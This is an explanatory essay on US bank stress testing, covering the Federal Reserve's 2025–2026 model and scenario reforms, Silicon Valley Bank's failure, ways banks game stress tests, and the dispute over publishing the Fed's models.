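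*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Fed staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), says that the model and scenario changes together should not materially alter total requirements. The main reason is that a new model of banks' revenue would make projected income less sensitive to a bank's recent performance, which would largely offset the smaller losses. If the invented bank's $4bn loss consisted of $7bn of losses minus $3bn of income, the new models might project $6bn of losses and $2bn of income, for the same $4bn net loss.

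Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, so banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. He gave no figures for this prediction. 鲍 reports that the Fed returned to this part of the test in September 2026, when it asked for comments on a better model of noninterest income, such as fees, to reflect the different ways banks earn money. An offset across the whole industry can also hide large changes at individual banks, since a bank that mostly makes loans and one that mostly earns fees depend on different models.

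The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out model changes for the 2026 test. Banks' combined capital fell less in that test than in any since 2020, according to Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). The smaller fall can't be attributed to the models alone, because the banks and the scenario had also changed, and Barr had called the proposed scenario mild by past standards. To isolate a model's effect, supervisors have to run the old and new versions on the same banks in the same scenario. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* explains that the Fed did this in December 2025, when it published the 2025 projections beside hypothetical ones from the proposed models.

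### Two scenarios with nearly the same answer

A new scenario may add less information than its details suggest. In 2014 the Fed published results for an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Each specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt banks in very different ways.

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, a paper for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, compared the losses. For each of 30 banks, they took the loss rates on up to seven kinds of loan and fitted a straight line:

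severely adverse loss rate = *a* + *b* × adverse loss rate

The line explained 96% of the variation on average, and *b* was mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. At Bank of America, for example, losses were just over 25% higher in the harsher scenario for every kind of loan. The researchers called this puzzling and thought it reflected the testing process more than how banks would really lose money.

Some of the fit is unsurprising, because credit card loans lose more than mortgages in almost any recession. But when Glasserman and Tangirala compared different banks' losses on the same kind of loan, the line still explained at least 90% of the variation.

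Results were also predictable from one year to the next. Among the 18 banks in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, the correlation between each year's projected dollar losses was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. Large banks have large losses every year, which inflates that figure. For losses as a percentage of loans, the correlation was 0.90, excluding one extreme value. The researchers also found no significant link between a bank's projected losses in 2014 and its share price movement after the announcement, unlike in 2009, when investors learned something new.

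A predictable result can still be accurate, since a bank's loans usually change slowly. But banks may learn to avoid the losses the test measures and take on others that it doesn't. The Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* points out that the Fed has used only one scenario of this kind since 2020, so nobody can repeat the comparison of scenarios on recent results.

### Model monoculture

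Former Fed chairman Bernanke (2013) warned in *Stress Testing Banks* that banks might replace their own risk models with the supervisor's to make the tests easier to pass. Every model has blind spots, and when banks use different models, some banks may notice a danger that others miss. If they all used the same model, which Bernanke called a "model monoculture", they would all have the same blind spots.

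The Fed once relied partly on banks' own stress tests to prevent this. In 2011 William Dudley, then head of the New York Fed, compared a supervisor who tells banks exactly how to run a test to a parent who does all of a child's homework and never learns whether the child can do it alone. The original rules required every bank with more than $10bn of assets to test itself. Now only the eight most important banks must do so every year. Some other large banks do it every two years, and most banks with less than $250bn of assets are exempt.

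There is some evidence that the banks themselves have become more alike. Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, measured how closely banks' share prices moved together after removing market-wide movements. The average correlation between two banks was at most 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Insurers and other financial companies showed no similar rise.

Other changes after the crisis, such as new monetary policy, could also have made banks' shares move together, but the correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. This suggests that the tests caused some of the increase but probably not most of it. More convincing evidence is that banks became more similar to the other tested banks after failing a test. Tested banks also became more exposed to risks unrelated to the variables in the scenarios.

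### Three remedies and a more radical one

The simplest remedy for an uncertain model is to choose cautious assumptions. For example, the Federal Reserve (2017) proposed that if a bank's data on a group of loans were too poor to model, the Fed could assign those loans a loss rate at the 90th percentile, higher than about nine in ten of the rates available for comparison. Barr also defends caution as a way to allow for what the models omit, such as the damage that several large, troubled banks would do to one another.

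But a margin of safety helps only if it is about as large as the error. OFHEO's extra 30% would have raised the original model's final requirement from 0.51% of the loans to 0.66%, while the best model's requirement was 3.70%.

Using several models gives supervisors an idea of how large the error might be. Bernanke, like Schuermann, thought differences between the Fed's results and the banks' own were useful for this reason. If OFHEO had seen all three estimates in mid-2007, the gap between them would have been a sign that something was wrong. But in 2005 the same three models would have falsely reassured it, because they all left out new business.

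The third remedy is to use more scenarios, which have to differ in kind and not just in severity, as Glasserman and Tangirala recommend. OFHEO's test had two scenarios, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates, but both used the same mild path for house prices. Glasserman and Tangirala also make the more ambitious suggestion of modelling how trouble spreads between banks. According to 鲍, the Fed has taken a small step by deciding to give banks with large trading businesses two market shocks each year and count the worse result.

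The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would go further and prohibit financial regulators from modelling risk at all, in favour of a simple, conservative capital ratio. Regulators would no longer depend on models, but they would still have to choose the right ratio. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a simple ratio too, and they reported enough capital to meet it until the government took them over. Between 2008 and 2010 their capital shrank by $232bn, or about 4.5% of the mortgages they had held or guaranteed in mid-2008. That was about ten times the flat minimum for a guaranteed mortgage, which was 0.45%.

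## Silicon Valley Bank: a bank and a risk the test did not cover

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed because of a risk that their stress test measured badly. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with about $212bn of assets, failed in March 2023 having never taken the Federal Reserve's test. It would probably have passed, because its main weakness was that it would lose money if interest rates rose, and the test's severe scenario assumed a recession with low or falling rates.

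### How the bank failed

SVB's customers were mostly technology and life-science start-ups. During the investment boom of 2021 they raised large sums and deposited them at the bank, which tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, reports that the bank put 55% of its assets into securities, more than double the share at comparable banks. Many of these were government-backed mortgage bonds maturing in ten years or more.

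Such bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays $2 a year on $100 is worth about $77 once new bonds pay $5. In 2022 the Fed raised rates quickly to fight inflation. That same year SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because its managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce its profits.

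The losses hardly showed in the bank's accounts. SVB classified 78% of its securities, about $91bn, as "held to maturity", which let it record them at cost rather than market value. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their market value by roughly 6%, or $5.6bn, so a rise of 2.5 points would cut it by about $14bn, slightly more than the bank's entire common equity of $13.7bn. Yet SVB reported a capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, about two points above the average for comparable banks.

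SVB could have lived with these losses for some time if its depositors had stayed, because the bonds would eventually repay in full. But new investment in start-ups was drying up, and the companies were spending their cash. About 94% of the bank's deposits were also uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The end took three days:

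- On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn and planned to raise $2.25bn of capital.
- On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40bn.
- On 10 March, the bank expected to lose over $100bn more, and California's bank regulator closed it that morning.

Actual and expected withdrawals over the two days came to about 85% of SVB's total deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19bn in deposits over 16 days before it failed. SVB's failure cost the American deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1bn, according to a report by the Fed's inspector general quoted by beSpacific.

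### Why SVB had not taken the test

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the Fed to test banks with at least $50bn of assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250bn and let the Fed decide how to treat banks with $100bn to $250bn. In 2019 the Fed chose to test most of those banks only in even-numbered years.

The rules also gave growing banks time to prepare. If a bank's average assets passed $100bn by the end of September, the testing rules applied to it from January of the second calendar year after that. SVB passed $100bn in June 2021, so the rules applied to it from January 2023. Its first test would have been in 2024, the next even-numbered year, but the bank failed more than a year before the results would have come out. The Federal Reserve calculates that under the old rules SVB would have been tested every year from 2020.

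The 2018 law also ended the requirement that SVB run its own annual stress test, which it had done since 2014. Under the old rules, a bank of its size would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses. The Fed thinks this might have helped SVB notice them. That would fit the European evidence that banks become more careful when they have to defend their own projections. But the way SVB treated the internal tests it did run makes it less certain that the exercise would have helped.

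### Whether the test would have caught the problem

The Fed's scenarios reflect American recessions since the Second World War and start mainly from the rise in unemployment (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The other variables have to be consistent with that rise. The Fed usually cuts interest rates in a recession, so a severe scenario normally has low rates, which help a bank that owns long-dated bonds.

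Outsiders can't run the Fed's models on SVB's confidential data, but some have made rough estimates. Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, compared SVB with the 33 banks in the 2022 test. Those banks' combined Tier 1 ratio fell from 14.1% to 11.4% in the severe scenario. SVB started at 14.9%, so the same fall would have left it at 12.2%, about twice the 6% minimum. Its ratio might have fallen less, because it held few loans and the scenario's losses came largely from loans. A banking analyst quoted by the NZ Herald thought SVB would also have passed the 2023 test.

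The Fed had tested banks against rising rates before. In 2013 and 2015 it gave them a scenario that combined a mild recession with inflation above 4% and a rapid rise in short-term rates, CU Times (2023) reports, and all 31 banks passed the 2015 version. The 2022 test also included rising rates in its baseline forecast. But capital requirements depended on the severe scenario, so the baseline's rising rates, which were more dangerous for SVB, would not have affected its requirement.

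To find the problem, supervisors would have needed both a rising-rate scenario and a market valuation of all SVB's bonds. Under the test's existing measure of capital, the projected ratio would have included lower interest income, but not the fall in the market value of the bonds SVB was holding to maturity. The eased rules also let SVB leave out losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell. Counting those losses would have lowered its ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still far above the minimum.

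### Why a capital test says little about a run

Suppose a bank has $88bn of deposits and $12bn of equity, and has spent all $100bn on bonds that would now sell for $85bn. If the depositors wait until the bonds mature, the bank can repay everyone. If they all withdraw their money tomorrow, it raises $85bn and can't pay the last $3bn. Each depositor is safe if the others stay, but has a reason to withdraw before they do. A test that records the bonds at $100bn shows $12bn of equity whether the depositors wait or withdraw.

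The standard liquidity test is the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's easily sold assets by the net withdrawals it could face in a 30-day crisis. The ratio must be at least 100%. SVB was not yet subject to this rule, but the Fed calculated that it would have met the reduced version meant for banks of its type, which counts only 70% of the withdrawals. Under the full version, which would have applied without the 2019 changes, its ratio would have been 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023.

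The February shortfall was about $14bn, which implies a full requirement of roughly $80bn. That is much more than SVB lost in deposits on the first day of the run, but far less than the $140bn it lost or expected to lose over two days. The rule's assumptions about withdrawals were too mild for a bank whose customers knew one another and could move their money by phone.

SVB's own liquidity tests did give a warning. From July 2022, the Fed's rules required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days in a stress test that it designed itself, and it repeatedly fell short. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* puts the shortfall at about $18bn at the end of August. SVB borrowed more and began arranging new sources of cash, but in October it also changed the test's assumptions, which lowered the liquid assets it needed by about $13bn. Similarly, when a measure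 of its interest-rate risk exceeded the bank's own limit in April, SVB assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk although the bank still owned the same bonds.

Supervisors knew about the liquidity shortfalls and the October changes. They planned to check the new assumptions in a 2023 review and continued to rate SVB's liquidity as satisfactory. Both they and the bank called the 30-day gap "operational", meaning SVB had the assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the gap broke its rules and should have led to an order for immediate action. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they never delivered.

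SVB's internal test was too lenient, yet it still showed a serious shortage eight months before the run, and neither the managers nor the supervisors did enough about it. This failure to act weakens the usual defense of imperfect tests more than the missing scenario does, because that defense depends on someone acting on a bad result.

A liquidity test can also include a practical exercise, such as taking a trial loan from the Fed's emergency lending facility. SVB did not take one in 2022, and during the run it could not move its bonds to the facility fast enough to borrow against them. According to the Fed, better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

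Credit Suisse also suffered heavy withdrawals, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS nine days after SVB closed. The EU-wide stress test did not cover the Swiss group, though people sometimes count the case as a failure of European stress tests. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, was responsible for testing the group. The Federal Reserve tested only its American business, which passed in June 2023, three months after the sale was agreed, but a subsidiary's pass is weak evidence of whether customers will keep their money with its parent.

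### Scenarios that do not set capital requirements

The Fed responded partly by running extra scenarios alongside the main test. It calls them exploratory because they do not affect any bank's capital requirement. Barr, who introduced them as vice chair for supervision, says they helped the Fed understand a wider range of risks.

Two of the 2024 scenarios dealt with problems like SVB's. The Federal Reserve's *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* (2024) explains that all 31 tested banks had to assume that interest rates rose and that a fifth of their non-interest-bearing deposits suddenly became time deposits, which pay interest and stay for a fixed period.

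| | Severe recession | Moderate recession |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 6.7% |
| Peak inflation | 6% | 5.3% |
| Fall in combined capital ratio | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Lowest combined capital ratio | 10.0% | 11.6% |

The change in deposits alone lowered the combined ratio by 2 to 2.5 points. Banks made up for this by earning more on their loans and other assets as rates rose, and the Fed concluded that large banks could withstand this kind of shock.

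That is useful evidence about the cost of keeping depositors, but these scenarios did not simulate a run like the one that caused SVB to fail. In the scenarios, the money stayed in the banks, and the models assumed that each bank kept its assets at the same level.

The Fed also published only combined results, which can hide a single weak bank from depositors and investors, though supervisors can see the individual figures. If a group of banks has $10tn of risk-weighted assets and one of them loses $13.7bn, the amount of equity SVB had, the combined capital ratio falls by less than 0.2 percentage points.

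Two more scenarios applied to the trading businesses of the eight most important banks. Long-term interest rates rose sharply in one and fell in the other, and in both, each bank's five largest hedge fund counterparties collapsed. Total losses were similar, at 1.0% to 1.2% of risk-weighted assets. But different hedge funds caused the largest losses in each scenario, so the second revealed connections that the first did not.

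In 2025 the Fed examined how banks would cope with trouble among other lenders, such as private credit funds. In its test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell only to 11.8%, according to the consultancy iason (2025). In an exploratory exercise, the Bank of England asked other financial firms as well as banks how they would react to a jump in British bond yields. Some overestimated how much cash they could raise, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England’s First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. A supervisor would have difficulty finding such errors by testing each firm separately, since several firms may be counting on the same source of cash.

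The main American test has changed less. In the 2026 scenario, three-month interest rates still fall by 3.6 percentage points and ten-year rates by 1.8 percentage points (Federal Reserve, 2026). Rising rates are still a danger. American banks had about $394bn of unrealized losses on their bonds in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*.

Barr would also separate the main test from capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would set the buffers high enough to keep total capital from falling. Supervisors could then use many scenarios and change them freely. He accepts that the requirements would be less closely matched to each bank's risks. Banks may also take a test less seriously when a bad result does not directly raise their capital requirement. The ECB's cyber test suggests that close follow-up can make up for this, but SVB's supervisors did not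 follow up effectively.

### Two readings of the failure

Critics see SVB as evidence that the tests gave false comfort. The economist Will Diamond, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good is current stress testing?* (2023), went too far in calling the lack of rising rates in the 2022 scenario the biggest culprit, because SVB did not take the 2022 test. If it had, it would probably have passed when it should have failed, which might have made depositors and supervisors even slower to worry.

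In Senate testimony, the economist Kupiec (2023) makes a broader criticism. He says nearly all the corrections supervisors demanded from SVB concerned its models, procedures and internal limits, and none dealt directly with its unstable deposits or bond losses. He found this shocking because banks report the market value of the bonds they hold to maturity. On this view, elaborate testing can distract supervisors from a danger visible in the accounts.

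The Fed's review supports the opposite conclusion, that supervisors should have tested SVB earlier and against more kinds of stress. The Fed blames the 2018 law and the 2019 rules for weakening oversight, though it concedes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". The American Action Forum disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Fed's own rate increases. The Fed had an interest in how it divided the blame, but it also severely criticizes its own supervisors.

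The case for adding scenarios is stronger than the case for testing more banks. SVB would probably have passed three more years of the same recession test, although preparing for the tests might have improved its risk management. Supervisors could have tested for a rise in interest rates without predicting anything unusual, because the Fed's baseline forecast already included one, and its effect on a bond portfolio is easy to calculate.

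Adding a scenario after each failure still leaves the next danger untested. The Federal Reserve therefore suggests that supervisors also use reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work backwards to what could cause it. At Silicon Valley Bank, where 94% of deposits were uninsured, a run would have been one of the first causes to consider.

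## Gaming the American test, and the dispute over publishing it

When Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its internal liquidity test, it cut the liquid assets it needed by about $13bn without becoming safer. This was gaming, which means improving a test's result without reducing the risk the test is meant to measure. Banks have also found ways to game the Federal Reserve's stress test, even though the Fed runs that test with its own models.

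Gaming weakens the usual defense of stress tests, because a bank that can easily improve its result has less reason to hold more capital or manage its risks better. Gaming was also central to a dispute over whether the Fed should publish its models and let banks comment on them. The banks largely won that dispute in September 2026.

### Macro hedges

In the best-known American example, some banks in the late 2010s bought what they called "macro hedges". Barr describes many of these as short-term protection against a deep recession much like the one in the stress test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely.

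A put option on share prices works this way. It pays out if prices fall below a set level, and it costs little if that level is far below today's, because it will almost certainly expire worthless. The invented bank from earlier, which loses $4bn in the Fed's scenario, could pay $5m for a three-month option that yields $1bn if share prices halve. They do halve in the scenario, so the bank's projected loss falls to $3bn. In the late 2010s, that would have let the bank plan another $1bn of dividends and buybacks and still pass.

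Renewing the option every quarter costs $20m a year. If equity costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than deposits, operating with $1bn less equity saves $60m a year. The bank therefore gains $40m a year from a hedge it never expects to use.

In a real recession the hedge would probably fail. If share prices fell by 20% in the first three months, the option would expire worthless. The next one would cost far more, because a crash would no longer seem unlikely. The bank would have to pay the higher price or go without protection just as its loan losses began. Barr says keeping such hedges in place would have become prohibitively expensive.

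According to Barr, the hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks. He uses the case to warn of what banks might do if they could see the Fed's models. But the models were secret at the time, and that did not prevent the gaming. Banks only had to guess that the next scenario would be another severe recession with a crash in share prices, which was a safe guess. Supervisors ended the practice by examining what the banks were doing.

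### Window dressing

Each test starts from a bank's balance sheet on a single date, which the bank knows in advance. The bank can make itself look safer on that date and then change back, a practice called window dressing. For example, on 30 December the invented bank might sell $5bn of loans that would lose 10% in the scenario, then buy similar loans in mid-January. The sale would lower its projected loss by $0.5bn and its stress capital buffer by about half a percentage point for a year, although the bank would have reduced its risk for only two weeks.

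Barr expects more window dressing once banks know exactly which assets the models penalize. There is some evidence that tested banks already manage their figures around the tests. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (2020), compared tested and untested American banks. The tested banks' financial performance improved relative to the others' in the quarter when a test began, but the improvement soon reversed. This reversal is consistent with window dressing, but not with a lasting improvement in management. But a bank can time its profits without hiding any risk, so the finding does not show that the test results were misleading.

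### European banks that changed their models

Banks can influence the EU-wide stress test more directly, because they calculate most of the losses themselves. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) looked for signs that banks had adjusted their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests to keep their projected losses down.

Outsiders cannot see the banks' models, but they can partly reconstruct them. VoxEU's *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a summary of the research, explains that the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan, along with the scenario behind them. Researchers can use these figures to estimate how much a bank's projected losses change with, say, a deeper recession. They can then estimate the losses the bank's 2014 model would have projected in the 2016 test and compare them with what the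 bank reported.

Suppose a bank projected losses of 3.0% of its loans in 2014. Its 2014 model, given the 2016 scenario and the bank's 2016 loans, would have produced 4.0%, but the bank reported 3.2%. The total change of 0.2 points has two parts:

- Change in scenario and loans, with the model held constant: 4.0 − 3.0 = +1.0 point.
- Change in model: 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8 points.

Niepmann and Stebunovs found this pattern across the banks, with model changes reducing losses most where the new scenario would have raised them most. The model changes were larger at banks that relied more on their own models to set risk weights, and so had more freedom to adjust them. These changes also help explain why markets reacted differently to different banks' results.

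The researchers conclude in VoxEU that some banks made the test significantly less severe by manipulating the results. The pattern alone doesn't prove intent, because banks also revise their models for good reasons, such as better data or criticism from supervisors. In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, a response from the ECB, Kok (2018) says the central question is whether banks "game" the test by systematically changing their models.

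Estimation errors could also create a link between the two parts, even if no bank is gaming the test. If the researchers overestimated what the 2014 model would have produced, they would overstate both the rise caused by the scenario and the cut caused by the new model. In the example, if the right figure was 3.5% instead of 4.0%, the scenario added only 0.5 points and the model change removed only 0.3. Such errors don't so easily explain why the changes were larger at banks with more control over their models.

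American banks have fewer opportunities of this kind because the Fed calculates their losses itself. The Fed's new revenue model may give them more, because it uses the industry's own estimates of some income and costs.

### How serious gaming has been

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued in 2024 that concerns about gaming were "misplaced or significantly overstated". It had a reason to play down the problem because it wanted the Fed to publish its models, but some evidence supports its argument. Supervisors caught the macro hedges. Schneider and colleagues found that the large trading banks, which have the best means to game a test, faced the toughest tests and failed more often than others. And American banks' equity as a share of total assets has nearly doubled since 2006, an improvement that a hedge can't produce.

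The American evidence doesn't show that gaming would stay at this level if the Fed published its models, because almost all of it comes from years when the models were secret. Supervisors can also count only the gaming they notice. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital would be lost as a result. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that loss, though it matters more than any other estimate in this dispute.

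### How the buffer led to a lawsuit

The dispute grew out of changes the Fed made in 2020 to satisfy the banks. The banks had complained that the annual review of capital plans was unpredictable and separate from the ordinary capital rules, and that its qualitative part was subjective. The Fed responded by creating the stress capital buffer and moving the qualitative assessment into ordinary bank examinations.

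Barr now thinks this moved the test too far from supervision toward regulation. The Fed could no longer consider a bank's particular business as fully when deciding how much capital the bank needed. The test also became easier to challenge in court. In American law, an agency that makes a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. The Fed could present its models as a tool when it was judging individual capital plans, but once the models fed into a formula, they largely determined each bank's legal requirement.

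In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would reform the test, citing recent changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports their argument that the Fed should have to put its scenarios through public comment, and they argued the same about its models. A later joint industry letter to the Fed, SIFMA's *Federal Reserve Stress Test Proposal (Joint Trades)*, cited a 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court said that public comment gives people fair warning of changes in the law and a chance to be heard.

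The two sides jointly asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared new rules. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the Fed committed to disclosing its models, taking comments on each year's scenarios and on important model changes, and revising the way it designs scenarios. So it had agreed to the main things the banks wanted before its board voted on a detailed proposal. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable.

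### The two proposals of 2025

The Fed's first proposal, in April 2025, would set each bank's buffer from the average of two consecutive tests. It would also move the date the buffer takes effect from 1 October to the following 1 January, giving banks three more months to adjust. Barr voted against the proposal.

The larger proposal followed on 24 October. The Fed published its models for comment, along with new rules for designing scenarios and the scenario it planned to use in 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out the calendar proposed for later years:

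- By 15 October, the Fed publishes the next year's scenarios and allows at least 30 days for comments.
- By 15 February, it publishes the final scenarios.
- By 15 May, it publishes full documentation of its models.

The Fed would also have to take and respond to comments on any "material" model change before using it. A change would count as material if it moved any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. For the invented bank, 0.2 points is $0.2bn, which is a low threshold. Together, the model changes that Barr criticized for adding about $115bn to projected capital would exceed the 0.1-point threshold roughly ten times over.

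The new calendar gives banks time to adjust their balance sheets to the scenario before the test. The Fed used to publish its scenario in February, after the year-end date of the balance sheets it would test. For the 2026 test, banks saw the proposed scenario almost ten weeks before the end of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described the final version as substantially similar. A bank could have used those weeks to sell assets that would do badly in the scenario or to buy hedges that would do well. Testing balance sheets from a date before the scenario comes out would remove this opportunity, though a bank could still exploit a known fault in the models.

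### The frozen buffers and the 2026 test

Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, said the Fed had to freeze banks' buffers in February 2026 to keep the tests credible, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The freeze at least removed the reward for gaming the 2026 test, since a better result could not lower a bank's requirement.

Barr dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he objected that the freeze kept requirements at outdated levels when the Fed could have based them on banks' current risks. He saw the freeze as an early sign that public comment would cause the tests to stagnate.

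As a side effect, the freeze left current buffers based on the milder 2025 result alone. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by only 1.8 in 2025. If the Fed had adopted averaging in 2025, as first proposed, it would have used a fall of about 2.3 points. For the invented bank, that half-point difference would be worth $0.5bn of capital. The actual effect on requirements was smaller, because many banks are at the 2.5% floor.

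Using the 2026 results, as Barr wanted, would probably not have raised capital requirements either, because the combined ratio fell by even less in that test than in 2025. His objection to the freeze was therefore about matching requirements to current risks, not simply keeping them high.

In his February statement, he also criticized the Fed for adopting several model changes that made the 2026 test milder and leaving out others that would have kept it realistic. The Fed described the 2026 models as largely unchanged. According to FindKnowDo, house prices fell somewhat less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous year's, but share prices and commercial property prices fell more.

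鲍 reports that after passing the test, large banks broke the 2019 record for payouts through dividends and buybacks. The 2026 results could not have caused this by lowering capital requirements, since those were frozen, but the payouts show how quickly spare capital can leave a bank.

### The final rules and the start of averaging

The Fed's board adopted both reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals and also settle the models for the 2027 test.

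BankRegReports' *Bank Stress Testing Explained*, a guide from a data company, says the first averaged buffers take effect on 1 January 2029. News reports give 2028 as the start of averaging. *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, a report of the Fed's statement by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says the Fed delayed averaging because it wanted to use only results from models that the public had been able to comment on. The 2027 test will be the first of these, so the Fed can't average two such tests until it has the 2028 results.

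The Fed expects the reforms to reduce yearly changes in capital requirements by about 50%. Simple algebra shows where a figure like that could come from. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be a bank's projected falls in capital in the first, second and third years.

- Without averaging, the third year's requirement differs from the second year's by *x*₃ − *x*₂.
- With averaging, it moves from (*x*₁ + *x*₂) ÷ 2 to (*x*₂ + *x*₃) ÷ 2, a difference of (*x*₃ − *x*₁) ÷ 2.

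If results move up and down at random, *x*₃ is typically as far from *x*₁ as from *x*₂, so averaging halves the typical change. The benefit disappears if a bank grows steadily riskier. If its projected falls are 3, 4 and 5 points, its requirement rises by one point in the third year under either method, but the averaged requirement is based on a fall of 4.5 points rather than the latest projection of 5. Averaging removes some of the noise from the models but makes requirements respond more slowly to real changes in risk.

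### The case for publishing the models

One argument for publishing the models is legal accountability, and it applies whether or not publication improves the test. Capital requirements affect how much a bank can lend and what it can pay its owners. Deutsche Bank's American arm must hold a capital ratio of 16%, and most of that comes from a buffer calculated with models it could not fully examine. A company can normally read a rule that costs it billions of dollars, point out mistakes and challenge the result. Bowman complained, in remarks reported by the ABA Banking Journal, that the test had offered no "meaningful appeals process".

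Publication may also make the models more accurate. After the October vote, the American Bankers Association and the other groups behind the lawsuit said anyone would now be able to review the models and suggest how they could better reflect risk. Academics and rating agencies, as well as banks, can look for errors. This is an advantage because the Fed has admitted that unintended volatility in its models caused some of the movement in results. Outsiders would find it hard to identify the cause of that volatility without seeing how the models work.

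The complaint about volatility is also well founded. The one-point difference between the 2024 and 2025 results was about as large as the effect of the new models Barr objected to. Some of the change may have reflected safer banks or a different scenario. But a bank that can't predict its requirement has to hold spare capital or risk having to cut its lending or payouts at short notice.

The Bank Policy Institute adds that the Fed can take public comments and still change the test often enough to keep up with new risks. The Fed's commitment to consult every year makes this more plausible than it was for OFHEO, which never updated its model of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's losses. The banks still wanted more. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* (2026) called the October proposal an encouraging step but asked for further changes to align capital charges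 with risk.

### Barr's case against it

Barr accepts that the public should know how the test works, and says the Fed already published a good deal about its methods. He compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. A bank that knows the models can look for assets whose risks the models underestimate. Suppose the Fed projects a 3% loss on a type of loan, but a bank expects 8% based on its own data. The bank can earn the higher interest that a risky loan pays while holding capital for a safe one. If many banks find the same mistake, they will all buy the same assets, and the banking system will be most exposed where the Fed's models underestimate risk.

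He also expects comments to push the models toward lower loss estimates, because banks have an incentive to point out where a model overstates losses but not where it understates them. Six trade associations sent the industry's letter of February 2026. The think tank Better Markets warned that the proposal would turn the test into a "charade", but few groups have both the expertise and a financial reason to argue for higher requirements. If the Fed corrects only the mistakes it hears about, its models could become more accurate on each point that banks raise and still become too lenient overall.

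Some early evidence supports this. FindKnowDo notes that the final market shock for 2026 included smaller shocks to some government-backed mortgage bonds and commodities. Barr also points out that the test still ignores an accounting standard that requires banks to set money aside earlier for expected loan losses. Banks already have to follow the standard in their accounts, and he says including it in the test would raise capital requirements considerably. Two examples are too few to establish his prediction, and the Fed may have had good technical reasons for either choice.

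OFHEO's published model is a clearer precedent for Barr's concern about stagnation. Every year, the Fed would have to propose changes, read the comments and answer them before it could run the test. Barr doubts the Fed has enough staff to do this on schedule. Because the threshold for a material change is so low, the Fed's modelers may prefer to leave a flawed model alone.

Banks might hold less capital if they could predict their requirements, even if the requirements stayed the same. The invented bank holds 12% although its requirement is 9%, partly because next year's requirement might be higher. If it could predict that requirement closely, it might decide that 10% was enough and pay $2bn to its shareholders. The banks see this as more efficient planning, but Barr thinks the extra capital is a useful protection at no cost to the public. He also thinks banks would invest less in their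 own risk management and rely on the Fed's models, which could lead to the model monoculture that Bernanke warned about.

Publication is also hard to reverse. If the Fed finds that banks are gaming the models, it can change them, but the versions it has published will stay public. Barr thinks the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models before disclosing them.

### When secrecy does more harm than good

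Economic theory does not fully support either side. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show that hiding a regulator's model, which is commonly recommended to prevent gaming, can also discourage banks from making investments that would benefit society.

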